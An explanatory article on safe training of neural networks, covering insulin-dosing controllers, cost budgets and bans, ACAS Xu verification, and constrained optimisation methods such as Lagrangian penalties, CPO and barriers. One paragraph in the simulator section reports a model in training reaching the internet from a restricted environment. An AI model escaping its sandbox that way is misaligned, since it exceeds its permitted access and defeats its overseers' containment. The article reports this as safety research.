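# Keeping neural network training safe in high-stakes systems

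## How training a neural network can cause harm

Safe training is the branch of machine learning that deals with the risks that a system may do harm while it is still learning, or may learn behaviour that fails once people rely on it. These risks matter most in safety-critical systems, such as insulin pumps, cars, aircraft and power grids, whose failure can injure people or do serious, lasting damage. Engineers have long written the software for such systems rule by rule, and could inspect each rule before switching the system on. A neural network acquires its rules through training, so engineers have to inspect the training too.

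### Learning from examples and learning by trial

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as glucose readings or the pixels of a camera image, and puts them through layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by the parameters, to produce a prediction or a command. At the start, the parameters are close to random and the output is useless. The training program runs the network on some data, scores how wrong the output was, calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would make that score better or worse, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs are usually good, but no person wrote the rule that produces them, and the rule is difficult to work out from the parameters.

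The source of the score depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, each example has a label, which is the right answer. To train a network to forecast blood glucose half an hour ahead, a programmer pairs old readings with the readings that followed them. The early forecasts will be bad, but they won't harm patients because they are only recorded in a file, not used for treatment.

Reinforcement learning supplies no right answers. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures success at the task. Researchers call the rule that picks each action from what the system observes the policy, and in current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts it to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

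maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also keep a second score, called the cost, which measures unsafe events. For instance, it might add 1 each time glucose falls below some threshold and 0 otherwise. Keeping the cost separate lets the designer cap the harm, so that good performance on most days can't cancel out a dangerous night.

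To find out which actions earn reward, the system has to try some whose results it does not know. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe this exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given current information but teach the system about its environment. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action the rest of the time, without accounting for danger. With ε at 5 per cent and a dosing decision every five minutes, an insulin controller would give about 14 random doses a day. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, warn that this kind of trial and error could cause dangerous hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) and put a patient in hospital.

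### A controller that learns to dose insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the years, and too much can lead to coma or death. An "artificial pancreas" links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network as that algorithm. Every five minutes, the network takes as input the past four hours of glucose and insulin values, 48 of each, and outputs a dose. The discount factor γ is set at 0.99, so a reward one day ahead counts for about 6 per cent of an immediate one.

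Their reward is the negative of a published score of clinical risk, the Magni risk function. For a glucose reading g in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL),

risk(g) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The score is zero at a glucose level near 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280. It rises faster below 70 than above 280, reaching about 84 at 40 mg/dL but only 56 at 400. This is consistent with the medical risk, since low glucose causes harm sooner.

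On its own, though, this reward could have trained a dangerous controller. Because risk is never negative, the reward is never positive, and every further five minutes of simulated time lowers the total. The controller could therefore lose the least by letting glucose reach unsafe levels, which ends the run early. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 points for any run in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. With this penalty, on more than 2.1 million hours of data from 30 simulated patients, the controller's median risk was 4.24, compared with 8.34 under baseline control, and the total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6.

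### Two aims under one name

An insulin controller can hurt a patient during training, by trying a bad dose in order to learn from it, or afterwards, by giving a bad dose that training never corrected. A developer therefore aims for both a training process that does no harm and a finished network that behaves safely. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. Fox and colleagues trained their controller on simulated patients, so the training could not have harmed anyone, even if it had produced a lethal controller. A controller might also learn on a real patient in tiny, closely supervised steps that harm nobody, and then fail when the patient takes up running.

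The literature tends to group safety during training with safety after deployment, though they are different aims. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which gave the field its standard classification, covers work that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". It sorts the methods into two families. The first changes what the system maximises, for example the worst-case outcome instead of the average, or reward subject to a constraint. The second keeps the goal but changes how the system explores, using demonstrations, advice from a teacher or a measure of risk.

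Most work in the first family, they observe, aims to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safe exploration during training. Most of these methods have to enter risky situations repeatedly before they can estimate the risk well enough to avoid them. In a helicopter task, a learner can crash many times before it reaches a safe policy. Scoring can hide these crashes. For example, a 2009 reinforcement learning competition with a helicopter task judged entrants on their performance after the learning phase.

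A year after the survey, Amodei and colleagues named safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Three of the five concern the goal: side effects that the goal ignores, ways of gaming the reward, and goals that are impractical to check often. The other two, safe exploration and distribution shift, can arise even when the goal is right, and they roughly match the two aims. Safe exploration means, for example, that a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distribution shift occurs when the data or system behaviour encountered in use differs from that encountered in training, so habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well often under such a shift, and also to recognise when it is performing badly, because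 a network can be confidently wrong when it is far from its training data.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, uses "safe exploration" to mean that constraints must hold during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Later definitions of the whole field are stricter than the 2015 one, which accepted safety in either training or deployment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires safety "during training and deployment". That survey and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both treat one branch of the older classification, maximising reward under an explicit constraint, as the prevalent approach. Methods can still fall short of the stricter definition. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in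 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found that diabetes policies that kept to their safety limits in training often broke them on unseen patients.

### Simulators, records and real patients

The danger of the training itself depends largely on where it takes place. Training in a simulator involves no real patient and supplies as much data as the algorithm can use. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) report in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* that Fox and colleagues' approach used 7,000 simulated days of data, more than 19 years, and that another used 1,530 days. They point out that it would be unethical to let an algorithm control a real patient's glucose for years with no guarantee of safety.

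Glucose simulators still don't fully match the body. Almost all of them leave out exercise, stress and illness, according to Emerson and colleagues, who expect performance to drop in a real device for that reason. Better models can reduce the mismatch. Deng and colleagues fitted models of six individual patients to seven weeks of wearable-device records, with exercise estimated from heart rate, then trained dosing networks for two of them. Still, Amodei and colleagues think some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary, because many complex situations can't be simulated perfectly.

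A simulator also protects the outside world only while the system inside cannot reach it. An insulin network that outputs only a dose clearly cannot, but an AI system that writes code and operates computers might. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused training of its most capable models after a model in training reached the internet from a restricted environment. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety case as having "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training in October after tightening security.

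Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system on existing records, also avoids trying new doses on patients during training. The system learns from what clinicians or existing devices did and what followed, and takes no actions of its own. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, for example, describes an algorithm that learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. Emerson and colleagues trained policies on records from 30 simulated patients, so they could run the finished policies and observe the results. Training took less than a tenth of the data that trial-and-error learning needed to become stable. The policies raised the patients' time in the healthy glucose range to 65.3 per cent, from 61.6 per cent under the best existing method, without increasing low-glucose events.

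Treatment records don't show the effects of doses that nobody tried. Many methods that learn from these records estimate the long-run reward of each possible dose and favour the dose with the highest estimate. If no clinician gave a dose in a comparable situation, its estimate is a guess, and no experience during training will correct it if it is too high. A network that chooses the highest estimate therefore tends to choose the doses it has most overestimated. The algorithms that Emerson and colleagues tested counter this by keeping the network close to the recorded doses or by lowering the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

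Records can also misrepresent what happened. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, and researchers commonly average the results into fixed time slots before training. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined how this affects intensive-care data. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same slot, averaging made the insulin change appear to come first in more than 70 per cent of cases, as if it had caused the reading. The researchers then trained policies on simulated records. With four-hour slots, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. The usual check, which estimates a policy's results from the same records, did not reveal this. On averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies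 achieved.

The effect may be smaller in a real hospital, because the simulator gave the networks less information to fall back on. But most of the evidence comes from checks against past data. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026, of which 45 relied on past data alone and three ran a prospective trial in people.

Learning on the real system closes the gap between model and patient and lets the learner test its guesses, but every test affects someone or something. García and Fernández note that random exploration can damage or injure the learner and whatever is around it, and Frost and colleagues regard it as unjustifiable on patients outside a formal trial. Developers can shorten this stage by doing most of the learning elsewhere. Fox and colleagues took a network fully trained on one simulated patient and fine-tuned it for another, which reduced the data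 needed from the second patient.

Designers can also write an override by hand. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that abandons its learned policy and gains altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation has far more ways to fail, and its designers are unlikely to be able to write an override for each.

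## Stating what must not happen

A designer can state which outcomes are unacceptable and choose a training method that avoids them, instead of writing an override for each way a system can fail. The wording of that statement matters as much as the method, because if it permits a few accidents or omits one kind, a system can satisfy it and still hurt someone.

### Limits on cost

The usual way to write down a task with an explicit limit on cost is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman described in a 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task: its states and actions, the reward for each action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a cost budget, d. The aim is still to maximise the expected total reward, but only with a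 policy π that satisfies

J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here J_c is the expected total cost, discounted the same way as the reward. A task can have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for battery use, each with its own budget.

Because the budget applies to an average, single runs can exceed it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, worth 10 points of reward with 0.03 expected collisions, or a slow route, worth 7 points with none. Under a budget of 0.01 expected collisions per trip, the best policy chooses at random, taking the fast route with probability one third, and earns 8 points on average. About a third of its trips carry three times the budgeted risk. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with the general result that, when there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy can base each choice on the current state alone but may have to choose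 at random.

A policy that keeps to a budget of 0.01 expected crashes per episode (one complete run of the task) from the start of training can still crash about 100 times over 10,000 episodes. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms for this type of budget meet it only after training has converged, so early crashes can push the total higher.

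The discount factor γ can loosen the budget further. With γ at 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the total cost. A policy could crash at that step in a fifth of its episodes and stay within a budget of 0.01.

Designers can also limit something other than the expected total:

| Requirement | In symbols | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for expected total cost | J_c ≤ d | With d = 0.01 crashes per episode and no discounting, about 100 crashes in 10,000 episodes |
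| Limit on the probability of failure | Pr(any failure in an episode) ≤ δ | With δ = 0.01, about 100 episodes with a failure in 10,000, and any number of failures in each |
| Average limit at every step | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t | An unsafe event at any step, if such events are rare enough at that step |
| Strict limit at every step | Pr(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t | Any cost up to the limit, for any length of time |
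| Failure never occurs | Pr(any failure, ever) = 0 | No failures, provided the model of the system is right |

A budget for the expected number of failures also limits the probability of failure, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the expected number. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 1 per cent. But a low failure probability does not guarantee a low expected number. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes, and 50 times in each of those, has an expected total of 0.5 failures per episode. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per episode gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over 10,000 episodes.

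Strict limits at every step suit quantities that can do damage the first time they go too high. Kushwaha and colleagues cite torque in a robot's motors, pressure in a chemical plant and the size of a single drug dose. A designer can also require the total cost to stay within budget in every run, not only on average. This amounts to a strict limit at every step, since no step's cost may exceed the remaining budget.

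Averages also hide how harm is spread. An insulin controller that leaves a patient with low glucose for 10 minutes every night has the same average as one that does so for 200 minutes on only one night in 20. Conditional value at risk distinguishes them by averaging over only the worst cases, up to a chosen share of the total. Over the worst 5 per cent of nights, it is 10 minutes for the first controller and 200 for the second. Limits on this measure usually need specialised algorithms because they do not fit the standard mathematical formulation.

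### States that are already lost

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure set of states that the system must never enter, and requires the probability of entering it to be exactly zero. The system must therefore also stay out of any state from which it might be unable to avoid failure. The remaining states form the safe set, and from each of them some sequence of actions can always keep the system out of the failure set.

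For a car driving towards a wall, the failure set contains every state in which the car has hit the wall. If the car can brake at up to 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so the safe set contains the states in which the wall is at least that far away. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres. If the wall is 9 metres away, the car has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid doing so. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it will reach the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 3 m/s.

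A cost that counts only collisions stays at zero during those 1.4 seconds. A fixed minimum distance, a common requirement for self-driving cars, is not much better. A limit of 5 metres is too short at 10 m/s and needlessly long at 2 m/s, when the car can stop in 40 centimetres. The safe set accounts for both speed and distance, so it restricts the car only where necessary. At 10 m/s, the car can still accelerate briefly when it is 30 metres from the wall, but it has to brake fully at 10 metres. Safety filters rely on this distinction when they override unsafe actions.

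The safe set is only as accurate as the assumptions about the system. If rain halves the maximum braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 m/s doubles to 20 metres, and a car 15 metres from the wall cannot stop in time, even though the designer's calculation puts it in the safe set.

### A budget or a ban

The best argument for budgets is that in some tasks no policy can rule out harm. An intensive-care patient may die under any treatment, but a limit on the probability of death can still exclude the worse policies. The same is true during learning, since a legged robot that learns to walk from scratch will almost certainly fall.

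Budgets also make the trade-off between safety and reward visible. For the delivery robot, each extra 0.01 expected collisions allowed adds one point of reward, until the budget reaches 0.03. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this rate as the price of the constraint. A hospital or a regulator can look at the rate and decide whether to accept it. If the designer instead subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward, nobody chooses the number of collisions directly, and the number becomes clear only after training.

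Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept budgets for costs such as battery use and wear, but think no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They criticise the common practice of allowing an expected cost of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They think a number like this is an algorithm setting that has been mistaken for a definition of safety. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers specify the conditions under which a system must never fail in a certain way, and that an average over many runs cannot show that the system meets such a specification.

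Mathematically, a ban is a budget of zero for the average cost. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. This budget is hard to meet. Wagner and colleagues report that existing methods that learn without a model of their surroundings tend either to keep exceeding a zero budget or to make little progress on the task. They apply their own ban only to the finished policy and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, whereas Oh and colleagues require theirs to hold during training too.

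Many systems need both a strict limit and a budget. An insulin controller could have a strict maximum dose, which it can always stay under because it sets the dose, and a budget for time spent with low glucose, because glucose also depends on meals and exercise.

### Requirements on a network's output

Some networks only classify or advise, and something else acts on their output. For these networks, a designer can state an input-output property, which requires or forbids a particular output for every input in a certain region. A verifier, a program that proves or refutes such properties, can then check the whole region, including inputs nobody has tested.

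The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate them in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

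Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how safe these networks are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with the lookup tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the tables advise a turn.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for the networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It covers every input for which

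- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3 degrees either side;
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960.

For all of these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues tested this property on 42 networks, and the verifier proved it for all of them in just under eight hours in total. Tests on individual inputs could not have proved it, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

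The property guarantees sensible advice, but not that the advice will work. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count two aircraft coming within 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. By that definition, aircraft that meet the conditions of property 3 at the same altitude are already outside the safe set.

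Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft to find out whether the advice prevents collisions. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from near-collisions, they usually needed less than a minute to find a starting position from which the advice led to one. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the advice turned it back. They could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

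### When the requirement is wrong

A cost function can leave out a harm or measure it badly. If an insulin controller incurs a cost of 1 for every glucose reading below 70 mg/dL, a reading of 40 counts the same as one of 69, and the controller can stay within budget by replacing many mild lows with a few dangerous ones. If a car incurs a cost only for hitting walls, training will not teach it to avoid cyclists. Setting the budget to zero would not help, because hitting a cyclist would still add no cost.

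Summary measures can have the same weakness. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by simulating many flights with and without it and comparing the number of near-collisions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, such as the one where the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path.

Requirements can also forbid behaviour that is acceptable. Katz and colleagues' property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when an intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that the violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant. When checking property 8, however, the verifier found a real fault,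 an input for which a network's output contradicted the tables, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

Boniol and colleagues tested the properties directly on the tables that the networks are supposed to imitate. Property 3 held in all five tables, but four of the ten properties failed in at least one. Two of those, properties 5 and 7, failed only for previous advice that Katz and colleagues had not meant them to cover. The other two, properties 1 and 2, failed within their intended range, so even a network that copied the tables perfectly would violate them. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the correct description of the system.

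*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 combinations of property and network in the ACAS Xu test. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. Even with faster verifiers, someone still has to decide for each failure whether to retrain the network or rewrite the property.

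## Training under a cost limit

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single score, so designers have to build any cost limit into the training. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. The robot incurred massive costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

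### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method learns the penalty during training. It combines the expected total reward J_r, the expected total cost J_c and the budget d in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost and is never negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. The expression works as if an opponent picked λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy is below the limit, the opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the cost limit.

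Training approximates this contest by alternating two steps. With λ held fixed, it improves the policy on J_r − λJ_c. (The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy.) Any standard algorithm can do this if the designer replaces the reward r at each step with r − λc. The program then measures the new policy's average cost and updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The number η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose that d = 25, η = 0.05 and λ starts at 0:

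| Policy | Measured cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Second | 40 | 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Third | 24 | 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 | 2.45 |

The third policy meets the limit, but the first two broke it, which on a real robot would have meant collisions. The proofs that this method converges require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

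Even the right λ may not be enough to pick out the right policy. After the penalty, the delivery robot's fast route is worth 10 − 0.03λ points and its slow route 7, so the two tie at λ = 100. The best policy always takes the fast route when λ is lower, which exceeds the budget of 0.01, and always takes the slow route when λ is higher, which leaves the budget unused. If the robot fully optimises its policy after each update to λ, it will switch back and forth as λ crosses 100, and only the average over many policies can meet the budget.

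### Why the penalty oscillates

Similar swings occur in much larger tasks. Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the environments of Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety Gymnasium. This happens because λ adds up all the past excess. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the cost climbs again.

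A larger η made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less. Stooke and colleagues instead borrowed a standard tool from control engineering, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The designer chooses the three K values. With K_P and K_I both at 0.05 and K_D at 0, the costs in the table would give λ values of 3.5, 3.25 and 2.4. The penalty is twice as high after the first bad measurement and starts to fall while the cost is still coming down. In a real run, the higher penalty would also change the later costs. In tests with a 12-jointed robot, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high, and the derivative term removed the overshoot.

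Later results are less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the PID version adds more settings to tune. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a widely recognised problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but tests it only in simulation.

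A penalty that has settled can also become too low when the system learns a new skill. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a robot trained with a Lagrangian method roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its costs then rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting with a very high λ doesn't reliably prevent this, because λ may have fallen by the time the robot learns the skill. In their simplest tasks, a starting value of 1,000 kept the robot within the limit, but it could also reduce the reward substantially.

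### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), works out a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It was the first general method for neural network policies that aimed to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost, and how the reward and cost would change with each parameter.
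2. Set a trust region, which contains only policies similar to the current one. The average difference in their action probabilities, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, may be at most δ.
3. Treat the cost as a straight-line function of the parameters, and find the change within the region that raises the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within d.
4. If no change within the region can do that, take a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the region allows.
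5. Check the result against the sampled data, and shorten the step until the estimated cost is acceptable.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the current cost is 23. If the best step for reward would add 4 to the predicted cost, CPO must choose one that adds no more than 2. If the current cost is 40 and the trust region allows a reduction of at most 6, no permitted step reaches 25, so CPO takes a recovery step.

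If the program solved step 3 exactly, without the straight-line approximation, the new policy's cost would satisfy

J_c(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the discounted total cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, that total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

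The guarantee is even weaker in practice. A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO relies on approximations that hold only for small steps. It also estimates costs from a limited number of episodes. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash. The estimated cost is then zero, and the data don't show how to reduce the risk.

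Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin to the cost of each state, equal to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards. This almost completely offset the approximation errors in their tests. CPO held the cost close to the limit in all their tasks, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

This advantage has not held up on harder tasks. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were generally the safest. Methods like CPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained learning but were less safe, particularly on robots with many joints and sensors. However, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task at all with robot arms.

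### Staying inside the limit

Interior-point methods start from a policy that already meets the limit and try never to cross it. They maximise

J_r(π) + w × log(d − J_c(π))

The margin, d − J_c, is the unused part of the budget. Its logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero. This works like a Lagrangian penalty, per unit of cost, of w divided by the margin. With w = 5, the penalty is 1 when the margin is 5, and 100 when the margin is 0.05. Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, which starts to rise only after a violation, this one rises before a violation occurs.

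The barrier reduces the final reward, because the best policy under it stops short of the limit. For the delivery robot, with w = 0.1, that policy has 0.009 expected collisions and earns 7.9 points, compared with 0.01 and 8 points at the true optimum. A smaller w sacrifices less reward but makes the barrier steeper, so each step needs more care.

*IPO* (2019) added such a barrier to a popular algorithm for training neural networks. Stooke and colleagues object that the method needs a starting policy within the limit, which a randomly initialised network may not provide, and that noisy cost estimates can undermine it. A single long step can also jump over the barrier. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) identifies choosing the step size as the main challenge in staying safe while still converging.

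### Limits in learning from human feedback

Developers often train language models by having people compare two answers, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can also set a limit, for example on toxicity, which they usually enforce with a Lagrangian method. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that models should meet the limit throughout training, not only at the end, because people may evaluate or even deploy the intermediate models. They use a barrier to keep every model within the limit, including the slightly altered copies that their method learns from.

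In each round, evaluators first judge whether the current model's answers are harmless enough. The program estimates the margin from the share of positive judgements, then lowers the estimate to allow for error. Next, it nudges the model's parameters in many random directions, and evaluators compare the answers before and after each nudge. The program uses these comparisons to estimate which changes would make the model more helpful or more harmless. Finally, it takes a step short enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

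Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability no model breaks a limit, given several assumptions:

- The developer has a starting model that meets every limit with room to spare.
- Whenever the model is close to one or more limits, some change in the parameters moves it away from all of them at once.
- The model's output probabilities change smoothly with its parameters.
- A known formula relates the quality of an answer to the probability of each judgement.
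- The developer can generate both answers in a pair with the same random numbers, which makes small differences easier to detect.

The proof requires a lot of data. To get within ε of the best possible helpfulness, a model with n trainable parameters needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + n³ε⁻⁵ sample runs and ε⁻⁸ + n⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgements, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 64 for sample runs and by 256 for human judgements. Chen and colleagues stress that these first terms do not depend on n. But even with n = 8, the second term for human judgements is larger unless ε is below about 0.00003.

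The language-model experiment trained only eight parameters, added to a frozen model with 3 billion. Other models simulated the human evaluators, and the reported settings imply about 157 million judgements per run. The barrier method never broke the limit and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. A Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its intermediate models were over the limit. The intermediate models within the limit averaged 2.86, so if violations during training do no harm, a developer could do better by running the Lagrangian method and keeping one of these models. In a small artificial task with three limits, about two thirds of the Lagrangian method's policies broke at least one limit, and none of the barrier method's did.

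These limits also apply to averages, so a model that meets them can still give a harmful answer.

### Falling back on a policy known to be safe

Another way to stay within the cost limit is to mix each new policy with a cautious one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks with several competing rewards, such as speed and energy use. Before each episode, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If the estimate exceeds the limit, it chooses randomly between the two policies, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. With a limit of 25, a cautious policy that costs 10 and a new policy estimated to cost 40, it would choose each half the time, for an expected cost of 25.

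If the designer knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, every episode meets the limit with high probability. This guarantee treats the random choice between policies as part of the policy, so the expected cost is an average over that choice. In the half of episodes that run the new policy, the expected cost could still be 40.

If the designer knows no such policy, the algorithm has to find one first, and may break the limit while it searches. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the total violation during the search is at most the number of episodes it takes times the number of steps per episode. There are no violations after the search. Li and colleagues call the total constant because it does not grow with further training, but it can be large. The search can take on the order of H⁴S²A/ϱ² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states,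 A the number of actions and ϱ the margin of the safest policy. For a tiny task with 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 1, that is 4 million episodes, ignoring constants and smaller terms. The method also requires a finite list of states and actions, which rules out most robots unless the designer simplifies the task.

### When the budget is zero

A budget of zero rules out both the barrier and Li and colleagues' algorithm, since each needs a policy that costs strictly less than the budget. It also breaks the Lagrangian update, because the excess can never be negative and so λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues, who reject any budget for catastrophic failures, note that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value. The policy may be unsafe if that value is too low, or permanently overcautious if it is too high.

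CPO has a different problem with a zero budget, because it spends much of its time on recovery steps that ignore the reward. Suppose a robot must pass a hazard in a corridor to reach its goal. At first it sometimes hits the hazard, and the quickest way to reduce the cost is to enter the corridor less often. It may then never learn to pass the hazard safely. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO gets stuck in this way in a small example.

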